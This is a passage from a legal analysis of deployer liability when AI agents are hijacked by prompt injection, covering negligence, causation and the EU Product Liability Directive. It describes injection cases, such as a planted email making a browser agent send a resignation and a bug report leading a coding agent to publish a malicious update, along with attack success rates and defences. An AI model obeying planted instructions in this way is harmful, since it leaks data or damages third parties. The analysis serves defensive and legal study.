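The section again covers only legal agents, and some US courts also require that the supervised employee committed a wrong, which software cannot do. The victim can avoid both difficulties by pleading ordinary negligence in the use of a tool. An older version of the rule, § 213 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), fits the facts better because it covers the negligent use of improper "persons or instrumentalities" and the failure to prevent others from doing harm with instrumentalities under the principal's control.

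The relevant conduct is much the same under any of these headings. A clinic might choose a model with a poor record against prompt injection, give it the vague instruction to resolve every ticket, or never check what it sends. People make these decisions, so nobody has to ask what the assistant intended.

The court would then compare those decisions with what a reasonable clinic would have done. The Taskforce expects English judges to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, the choice of model and how the defendant tested it. It thinks professionals would probably breach their duty by adopting a new or untested system without proper checks, and would probably be negligent if they left the system's output without human oversight or put a client's confidential information into an insecure system.

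Common practice is relevant to whether a deployer took reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have received a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The federal appeals court in New York still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer therefore can't defend itself solely by showing that its competitors also let agents act without approval.

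There may not yet be much common practice to compare a deployer's conduct with. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says lawyers have struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what standard of care applies. Ball asks who should pay if a prompt injection leads an AI system to cause financial harm to an uninvolved third party. As one compromise for AI developers, Ball suggests an industry list of best practices that would protect companies that followed it from liability. No such protection exists for deployers, so published guidance is only evidence of what was reasonable.

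### What a deployer should know about the risk

Much of that guidance predates the incidents described earlier. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

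David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the 2025 edition of its catalogue of attacks, suggests designing systems on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Its recommendations include giving the model minimal privileges, requiring human approval for high-risk actions and clearly separating outside content.

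Some warnings also concerned specific products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, recalls EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data without any user clicking anything. After such a warning, a clinic that connects an assistant to both incoming messages and patient files would find it hard to call a leak unforeseeable.

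### Attack success rates

Model providers publish injection results in system cards, the technical and safety reports that accompany new models. Cross reports that on 7 October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection, which implies that about 2.87% of attacks succeeded. Direct attacks succeeded about 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August indirect attacks succeeded against the three versions of GPT-5.6 at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77%. The table adds Anthropic's figures, which VentureBeat and The Decoder reported.

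| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
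| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | About 2.87% | Cross |

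The rows do not form a ranking, because the tests used different attacks in different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 was very exposed in a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Some figures count individual attempts, while others count the scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

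A low success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 44% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers can learn from failures and a model that resists a message once may keep resisting it. A score of zero does not rule out successful attacks either. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they are not, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

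These figures help a claimant most when they show what a particular safeguard achieves. The safeguards tested with Claude Opus 4.8 cut successful browser attacks by a factor of 63. A deployer that turned off comparable protection to save money would have to explain that choice. According to the Decoder article, Anthropic claims near-immunity for Opus 5 when it runs in Anthropic's own software. A deployer that put the same model into different software could not assume the same result without testing.

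### The precautions a claimant would name

Narrow permissions limit the damage when an injection succeeds. The clinic could let its assistant open only the file of the patient who wrote the ticket, so that an injector could obtain one record instead of 2,000. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the coding agent in the package case could not publish updates, because the people who file bug reports can't. The firm could give that job to another agent, but it would have to prevent the first agent from relaying instructions to the second, as Grok relayed them to Bankrbot.

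The rule also prevents the agent from doing some useful work. Applied strictly, it would stop the manufacturer's agent from paying any invoice, since no supplier has the right to move money out of the manufacturer's account.

Separating untrusted text from instructions makes an injection less likely to succeed. Labelling outside text as data takes little effort but is unreliable. Filters that search for known phrases are weaker still, because an injector can keep rewording an attack. A stronger design, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, has one model plan the task without seeing outside text and another read that text without access to tools. Their system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Separation alone also does little about false information, such as a thief's bank details on an invoice, because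 there is no instruction to separate.

Human approval can stop a payment, disclosure or release before it happens. OpenAI designs its browser agent to ask before certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and tells users to check what they are approving. Approval takes staff time and delays the work, and people who see hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. Approvers also need to see the relevant details. A clerk asked to approve "$80,000 to the usual supplier" will miss the theft unless the request shows that the account number is new.

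Logging prevents little by itself, but a series of failed tool calls may reveal an injector who is still refining an attack. The logs must be stored and protected, and in the clinic's case they would contain medical information. Poor records can also hurt a deployer at trial. The Taskforce suggests that English courts could draw inferences in a claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep information contributed to the uncertainty. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

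Responding quickly to a reported flaw can be the least burdensome precaution, although the company needs someone to read reports and may lose a feature during repairs. Cline left Khan's private report without a substantive reply for 39 days, then removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of public disclosure. A claimant in a similar case would not need an expert to show that the company could have acted sooner.

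A deployer needs more or fewer of these precautions depending on what its agent can do. Khanna proposes a duty of care that draws on regulators' treatment of SQL injection, and would require closer oversight of agents that can change data or run commands, particularly in high-risk industries.

### The Hand formula applied to the records case

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, who had also written the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, a court should compare B with the reduction in expected loss.

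Suppose that injectors target the clinic's assistant 20 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each leak does $40 of harm to each of the 2,000 patients, or $80,000 in total. For $30,000 a year, the clinic could have an employee approve every message that contains patient records, which would cut the success rate to 0.5%.

| | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
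| Success rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected leaks a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Harm from each leak | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of approval | $0 | $30,000 |

Approval costs $30,000 and prevents $72,000 of expected loss, so omitting it is negligent. If the clinic introduces it, about one leak every ten years will still get through, and the affected patients will lose $80,000 between them. If the clinic had no other worthwhile precaution to take, they will recover nothing in negligence, and only strict liability would transfer their loss to the clinic.

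The one exception is that the clinic could be vicariously liable if the employee approved the message carelessly. Adding a human check therefore reduces the number of leaks but also exposes the clinic to liability for the reviewer's mistakes.

The result depends on several uncertain numbers. With the other figures unchanged, approval is worth its cost only if the clinic expects at least nine attempts a year, and nobody has good data on how often injectors target clinics. The result also depends on the model. If a better one let only 0.5% of attempts succeed without approval and 0.05% with it, approval would prevent $7,200 of expected loss a year, and the clinic could reasonably omit it.

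Another precaution can have the same effect. Suppose the clinic could restrict the assistant to one patient's file per ticket for $12,000 a year. A leak would then cause $40 of harm instead of $80,000. The clinic should take this precaution, and paying $30,000 for approval would then not be worthwhile. But if the clinic had already paid for approval, the $12,000 restriction would prevent less than $8,000 of expected loss, and the formula would not require it. The claimant would then argue that the clinic should have considered the cheaper and more effective measure first.

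The loss is also hard to estimate. Cross cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection, but an average is a poor guide to one clinic's loss. IBM's breach studies also measure costs to the organisation, such as investigation and lost business. A negligence court is instead concerned with harm to the patients, and putting a price on the exposure of someone's medical history is largely guesswork.

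Courts rarely do this arithmetic. US judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, and English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it, but without a formula. The calculation still helps show which facts matter and which side would benefit from proving them.

### Whether an incurable weakness makes deployment careless

A claimant could argue that the clinic should never have deployed the assistant. The clinic connected it to 2,000 patients' files despite knowing that strangers could redirect it and that nobody knew how to prevent this completely. David C's advice that some systems may be a poor use for a language model supports this argument.

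The Hand formula can test the decision to deploy by treating not deploying as a precaution, whose cost is the benefit the clinic gives up. Suppose a receptionist would do the same work without any leaks. With approval in place, the assistant costs the clinic and its patients $38,000 a year in checking and expected harm. Deploying it is reasonable if it saves $50,000 a year in staff time, but negligent if it saves only $20,000. If the clinic can restrict the assistant to one file per ticket, the total falls to about $12,040, and deployment is reasonable even at the lower saving.

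The claimant's argument is therefore strongest when the agent offers little benefit, can do serious harm and can't work with narrower permissions. Even then, courts usually prefer to ask whether the deployer should have taken a particular precaution, because judging the whole activity requires them to estimate its total value. The receptionist in the comparison is also unrealistically hard to fool. People fall for fraudulent emails and telephone hoaxes, and a business is not negligent merely because it employs people.

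The deployer would reply that the same evidence helps its case. If OpenAI cannot make its own agent immune to injection, a clinic cannot be expected to do so, and the leak does not prove that the clinic was careless. This argument is correct but limited. US and English courts sometimes infer negligence from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it, but an injection can succeed even when the deployer has been careful.

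The argument that injection is unavoidable because of a weakness in the model does not excuse a deployer's handling of permissions, approval and logs, which it controls. When OpenAI warned about injection, it also advised limiting the agent's access to logged-in accounts, giving it narrow tasks and reviewing its requests for confirmation. A deployer that cites the warning as proof that injection is unavoidable also admits that it had reason to follow the advice.

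Ramakrishnan's proposed "malfunction doctrine", borrowed from product liability, would make the deployer's argument harder to win at an early stage. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan designed the doctrine for claims against developers. A deployer would also reply that, after so many public warnings, nobody could legitimately expect a model to be immune to prompt injection. But patients who had never heard of prompt injection might still expect their clinic not to send their files to a stranger.

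Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence has always left some people uncompensated when the person who injured them was careful, so the remaining risk does not by itself make the framework inadequate. The objection is stronger for AI agents because the deployer chooses to take the risk and keeps the savings, while the patients who bear the remaining loss may not know that the clinic uses an agent.

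## Whether the injector's wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation

A claimant who shows that a deployer was careless must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. The deployer will answer that the injector caused it, and California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, leaves that defence open. US courts will often reject the defence if the deployer was careless because it left its agent exposed to injectors. English courts are more reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong.

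### Factual and legal cause

Under the "but-for" test, a defendant's wrongful conduct is a factual cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it (Robertson, 2009). The claimant must show that this is probably true, which courts often express as a likelihood above 50%. An injury can have several factual causes. In the records case, the leak would not have happened without the injector's ticket, but it also might not have happened if the clinic had taken more care.

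The test concerns the specific precaution the deployer left out. In the earlier calculation, having an employee approve messages cut the success rate of injections from 5% to 0.5%. If every attack that gets past the employee would also have succeeded without the approval step, approval stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise work. The patients could then argue that approval would probably have prevented their leak.

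Suppose instead that the clinic's only failing was to omit a filter that would have cut the success rate from 5% to 3%. The filter would have stopped only 40% of the successful attacks, so this leak would probably have happened anyway. The patients would lose, even though the clinic was careless. They would do better with evidence about the actual attack, such as logs that preserved the hidden text, because an expert could then test whether the filter catches it.

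Legal cause, which US lawyers usually call proximate cause, limits how far liability extends. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide to the common law, describes it as an evaluative judgment, often guided by common sense and policy. An intervening act occurs after the defendant's wrongdoing and before the damage, and it is a superseding cause only if it relieves the defendant of liability. The injector's ticket is plainly an intervening act, so the clinic and its patients would argue about whether it is also a superseding cause.

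### US rules on other people's crimes

Under an older approach, only the last wrongdoer counted as the legal cause. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates this with a train driver who carelessly fails to sound the horn. A careless motorist then pushes another car onto the track, and the train hits it. Even if the horn would have saved the victim, the train driver is not liable because the motorist's carelessness came later.

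The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), another American Law Institute summary of case law, treats crime differently. Under § 448, a deliberate tort or crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it. This rule does not apply if the defendant should have realised, when it was careless, that such an opportunity was likely to arise and that somebody might take it. A deployer's knowledge therefore matters when it sets up the agent and for as long as it leaves the agent running. A clinic that connected its assistant before the public warnings about injection and never reviewed that decision could not rely on its earlier ignorance.

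Under Section 449, if the likelihood of someone's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is criminal. A warehouse owner who leaves the doors unlocked cannot blame the burglar, because keeping burglars out is the main reason to lock them. Similarly, the clinic should limit what its assistant can send because a hostile stranger might write a ticket, so the stranger's hostility does not excuse the clinic for setting no limit.

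This principle long predates computer crime. The Supreme Court of California quoted an earlier version of § 449 in the 1940s. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted a lower court's ruling that even a deliberate crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks.

The harm must still come from the hazard that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her key in a parked car, and a thief who drove it away injured a stranger. The Supreme Court of California accepted that the theft would not excuse her carelessness towards the car's owners, but held that she owed no duty to the stranger. By the same reasoning, fraud and embarrassment are plainly among the risks of leaking medical records. If somebody used an address in the files to burgle a patient's house, the clinic would have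 a better argument that the burglary was a separate risk.

The *Restatement (Third)*, which covers physical harm, drops the word "superseding". Under § 34, a defendant whose carelessness combines with an independent act is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Under § 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a course text, finds that the newer rule leads to much the same conclusions as the older ones. Section 34's wording also fits an injector who planted instructions in a web page before the deployer switched its agent on, since the independent act need not come after the defendant's conduct.

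Goldberg and Zipursky use another train example to show what § 34 excludes. A badly made car stalls on the track, and a train driver who has plenty of time to stop runs it over out of malice. The carmaker is not liable for the death, because carmakers don't make cars reliable in order to protect owners from murderous train drivers. For this purpose, the driver's malice is no different from a sinkhole that opens under the car without warning. An injection would have to be about as unexpected for a deployer that gave strangers a way to instruct its agent to escape liability.

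Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement (Third)* overstates the law. They argue that its sections, read together, treat enabling someone else's wrong as ordinary negligence, although courts have imposed such liability only on limited grounds. Read that way, the *Restatement* might make a fertiliser manufacturer liable to bombing victims if it knew terrorists could turn its product into a bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court dismissed such a claim by the owner of bombed buildings. A deployer could cite that decision, but the comparison is not very close. The manufacturer could no longer control the fertiliser it had sold, while the clinic could change its assistant's access at any time.

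In California, the deployer must prove that the injector's conduct was a superseding cause, because the model jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* treats a third party's superseding conduct as a defence. The deployer would have to show that the injector's conduct was a highly unusual response to the situation, that the deployer had no reason to expect it, and that the resulting harm was of a different kind from what the deployer could have expected. After years of public warnings, few deployers could prove all three.

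### The English approach

English lawyers call an act that breaks the chain a *novus actus interveniens*, a "new intervening act". In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords allowed the owner's claim to proceed, but Lord Reid thought a third party's act would break the chain unless it was very likely, rather than just a foreseeable possibility.

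Later decisions show how much this can limit liability. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main and undermined a house. The tenant moved out, and squatters damaged the empty building. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable for the squatters' damage. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owners were not liable, partly because they did not know that intruders had started fires there before.

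English law has its own version of the principle in § 449. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for two hours and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the decorator was liable because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against. In *Rushbond v JS Design Partnership* (2021), an architect inspecting a disused cinema left a door unlocked, and intruders got in and started a fire. The Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the owner's claim before trial because the architect had arguably created the danger himself by unlocking the door.

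The clinic is more like the decorator than like the owners in *Smith*. Its patients trusted it with their files, as the householder trusted the decorator with the house, and the clinic made the attack possible by connecting the assistant to both tickets and files. The clinic also could not easily rely on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's leniency towards deployers of systems that pose no obvious danger, because its assistant reads strangers' messages and can send out medical records.

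Under Lord Reid's test, evidence about the frequency of attacks would still matter more in England. With 20 independent attempts a year and a 5% success rate, the clinic has about a 64% chance of at least one leak within the year. At a second clinic, with a success rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 10%, so a leak is foreseeable but would be difficult to call very likely. English patients would also still have to overcome the limits on privacy claims in negligence that defeated the customer in *Warren v DSG Retail*.

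### Hackers in data-breach cases

Companies have raised a similar defence in US courts after hackers stole their data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), discussed earlier, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered UPMC's argument that the theft of its employees' details was a superseding cause. The employees alleged that UPMC had required them to provide the details, then stored them on a system connected to the internet without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication.

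At that stage the court had to assume that these allegations were true, and it applied § 448. The alleged weaknesses gave criminals an opportunity, so the theft was within the scope of the risk that UPMC had created. The court drew on an earlier case about a dilapidated property whose condition invited outsiders to commit a crime there. It acknowledged that a crime is not foreseeable merely because someone could have imagined it. But the poor security itself made the theft foreseeable, and the employees did not need to point to an earlier attack on UPMC. Patients could make the same argument against a clinic that gave its assistant every file and checked none of its messages.

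Chief Justice Saylor (2018), in *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC*, agreed that the claim should proceed but disagreed with some of the majority's reasoning. Saylor would have based the duty on the relationship between employer and employee, and had difficulty with a duty to the public at large. The clinic would probably owe its patients a duty under either approach, but a deployer might owe one to a stranger harmed by an injected agent only under the majority's.

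The Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023) concerned a company that runs airport shops and restaurants. Carlos Ramirez had worked until 2014 for a business that Paradies later bought. In October 2020, attackers broke into a Paradies system and obtained the Social Security numbers of current and former employees. Paradies held these numbers for more than 76,000 people. Somebody then used Ramirez's number to claim unemployment benefits in two states.

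The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim because Ramirez had not shown why Paradies should have expected an attack, but the federal appeals court reinstated it. Under Georgia law, a careless defendant can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if it had reason to anticipate that crime. Paradies allegedly kept a large, unencrypted database connected to the internet despite industry warnings about ransomware. It also had more than 10,000 employees and $1 billion in sales, and the court inferred that a company of that size and sophistication could have foreseen an attack. The court did not expect Ramirez to describe Paradies's security in detail, since the victim of a breach may know only what the company has disclosed.

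The nature of the data can make up for the modest size of a business, which would weaken a small clinic's argument that the inference from size does not apply to it. CLM, an association for insurance claims professionals, reports that an appeals court applying Georgia law later found *Ramirez* persuasive in a case against a medical practice. The patients had alleged that medical identity theft was a growing crime and that the practice knew of the risk.

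A newer group of cases concerns MOVEit, a file-transfer product made by Progress Software. The criminal group Clop exploited an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to steal data from organisations including hospitals and banks. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older kind of attack. On 31 July 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts largely refused to dismiss two test cases, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents claimants. MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025) reports that the negligence and contract claims survived but some claims under state statutes did not.

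The organisations that used MOVEit also remained in the litigation, although the flaw was in their supplier's software. The law firm Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) quotes the judge's view that the claim against these "direct users" was plausible. Clop had already stolen data through two similar products, Accellion's and GoAnywhere, which gives the claimants some evidence that another attack was foreseeable. A deployer that blames its model provider for the model's vulnerability to injection is in a similar position to these users.

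These decisions only allowed claims to continue, and none established that a company had to pay. The Eleventh Circuit warned that Ramirez might find the next stage harder. But the decisions do show that a hacker's crime is not an automatic defence. The defence is weaker for a deployer in one respect, because its own agent sent the files.

### How precisely the deployer must foresee the harm

Whether an injection was foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically a court describes it. The clinic could easily have foreseen that some injected text would eventually cause a leak, but not that a particular sentence in a particular ticket would do so. Claimants will prefer the general description and deployers the specific one.

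Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them. Many US courts similarly ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, although an unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim.

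Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that judges should describe the harm in general terms when deciding whether an AI developer owed a duty of care. Some states, including New York, examine the particular facts at this stage. In Abungu's example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the developer could argue that nobody would have anticipated that exact error, and might win before a jury hears the case. Abungu would have judges accept as a general matter that autonomous agents can injure people through "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction". The patient's family would then not have to show that the scheduling error was predictable.

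Abungu argues that AI agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose designs that favour performance over interpretability, so developers should not be able to escape a claim by pointing to unpredictability that they built in.

The objection is that this category makes almost everything foreseeable, because misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly anything that could go wrong with an AI agent. Abungu also considers an argument by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make people more careful, since they cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that the category would settle only whether a duty exists, and a jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the particular harm was too remote. The proposal is also limited to personal injury, and Abungu thinks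 it might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

That reply answers much of the objection, but it also makes the proposal less useful against a deployer. Courts usually consider the injector's crime under proximate cause, which Abungu would leave unchanged. Abungu also discusses two scholars who come closer to the problem. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable at the proximate cause stage if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch thinks negligence can work if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user, and a deployer is a user in that sense.

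A court can avoid treating every harm as foreseeable by describing the risk in terms of the precaution the deployer failed to take. Limiting the clinic's assistant to one patient's file would have prevented the loss of 2,000 records whatever the hidden sentence said, so the clinic did not need to predict the sentence. If the injected text had instead made the assistant send a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, that limit would not have prevented the harm, and the patient would have to identify another failing by the clinic.

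### The package case

The package case has the longest chain of events, running from the injector's bug report through the coding agent and the update system to 4,000 strangers' machines. The software firm could argue that the damage is too far removed from anything it did.

The number of steps matters less than whether any step involved an independent and unexpected choice. The update system did what the firm had built it to do. The owners installed an update from a supplier they trusted, as software firms routinely ask customers to do. The agent's compliance with the injected instructions is also unlikely to count as a superseding cause, because §§ 448 and 449 concern the acts of a third person, and US law treats the agent as the firm's tool.

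The injector's choice was independent but hardly unexpected. The reason not to let an agent publish software after reading strangers' reports is that one of them may be hostile. Under § 449, the firm therefore could not rely on the injector's crime to break the chain of causation if giving the agent that power was careless. Factual cause is also easy to prove, since an agent without permission to publish could not have released the update. It would be harder to prove if the owners complained only that nobody had reviewed the update, because the firm could reply that a reviewer would have missed the malicious code.

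Defendants are ordinarily liable for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of harm, so the firm could not object that it expected 40 infected machines instead of 4,000. It has a better argument against people who never installed its software. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which contained fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. If the tampered update spread from one owner's machine to a neighbouring business, the firm would argue that it owed the business no duty for the same reason. The business could reply that such spread was foreseeable, citing NotPetya, malware that entered companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 and spread around the world.

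The chain can also include a second criminal. At Cline, somebody published the bad release using a stolen credential, which an earlier intruder had possibly obtained through an injection. Both crimes would still be within the risk, because companies protect publishing credentials to stop outsiders from stealing and using them. A claimant could also rely on Cline's later mistake in deleting the wrong credential. Only one crime came between that mistake and the release, and the claimant would not have to prove that an injection had happened.

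An English court would probably want more evidence that an attack on the firm was likely, even if it treated publishing the update as the firm's own act. General warnings about prompt injection might not be enough. A specific private warning, like the one Khan sent to Cline, would strengthen the owners' case much more.

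## Liability without fault: defective products and dangerous activities

Some claimants cannot prove carelessness, either because the evidence is inside the defendant's systems or because the deployer took every reasonable precaution. They must rely on strict liability, under which a defendant pays for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault. The claimant must still prove the harm and its cause, and must usually also prove that a product was defective or an activity was unusually dangerous.

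Courts developed strict product liability with manufacturers in mind. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The Supreme Court of California upheld her verdict in negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor would have held the company liable even without proof of negligence. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards that the public cannot, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. The court adopted strict liability for manufacturers in 1963. Traynor's reasoning applies more strongly to the company that builds an AI agent than to the business that uses one, so a deployer risks strict product liability mainly when it has also helped build or sell the agent.

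### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date before a May 2026 correction. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, but a substantial modification can make an old product count as new.

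Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished, with drafts in twelve other countries. Baird (2026), writing in September, expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn, so the count may have risen. France, Ireland and five others had not published a draft. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the victim may have to rely on the older national law or seek compensation from the state.

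The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

Only human beings can have a claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

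| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property used at least partly in private life | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Destruction or corruption of purely private data | Yes |
| Destruction or corruption of data used even partly for work | No |
| A leak of personal data | Not by itself |
| Money lost without any of the damage above | No |

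These limits exclude the invoice case, in which a company is owed money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money.

Most patients' claims in the records case would also fail. A patient who developed a diagnosed psychological illness after the leak could try to claim for it, but the defendant would reply that this was really a privacy claim.

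The package case fits best, though many of the 4,000 machines probably belong to companies. Suppose the tampered update destroys a freelance developer's laptop, which the developer also uses to watch films. The developer can claim for the laptop and for lost family photographs, but not for lost client files.

### Whether a vulnerable agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can be a defect, and a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm.

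A manufacturer would argue that, after so many public warnings, nobody is entitled to expect an agent to be immune to prompt injection. A sensible claimant would make the narrower argument that people are entitled to expect a coding agent not to publish software because a stranger told it to. The manufacturer can ensure this by withholding the power to publish. A warning alone would not protect the manufacturer, because under the recitals a list of dangers does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

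Article 11 includes a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is of little use here because prompt injection is well known, and a known defect falls outside the defence even if nobody could fix it.

The claimant ordinarily has to prove the defect and its causal link to the damage, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and they count a lack of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The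 defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 13 is probably the most important provision for injection cases. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. Once the claimant has established a defect, it therefore largely stops mattering whether the injector broke the chain of causation. Compensation can still fall if the injured person was careless, for instance by failing to install a security update, although the owners in the package case suffered harm because they installed one.

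### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A business that merely uses a finished agent is not liable under the directive, so the software firm in the package case could be liable only if it were more than a user.

The firm could be the agent's manufacturer, because Article 4 includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If the firm wrote the coding agent and connected it to a rented model, it put a product into service when it started using the agent commercially. The model would be a component, and its provider might also be liable unless the provider proved that the defect came from the firm's design.

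If the firm bought the agent, it could become a manufacturer under Article 8 by substantially modifying the agent outside the seller's control and then putting it to use. Product safety rules may define a substantial modification. Where they do not, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

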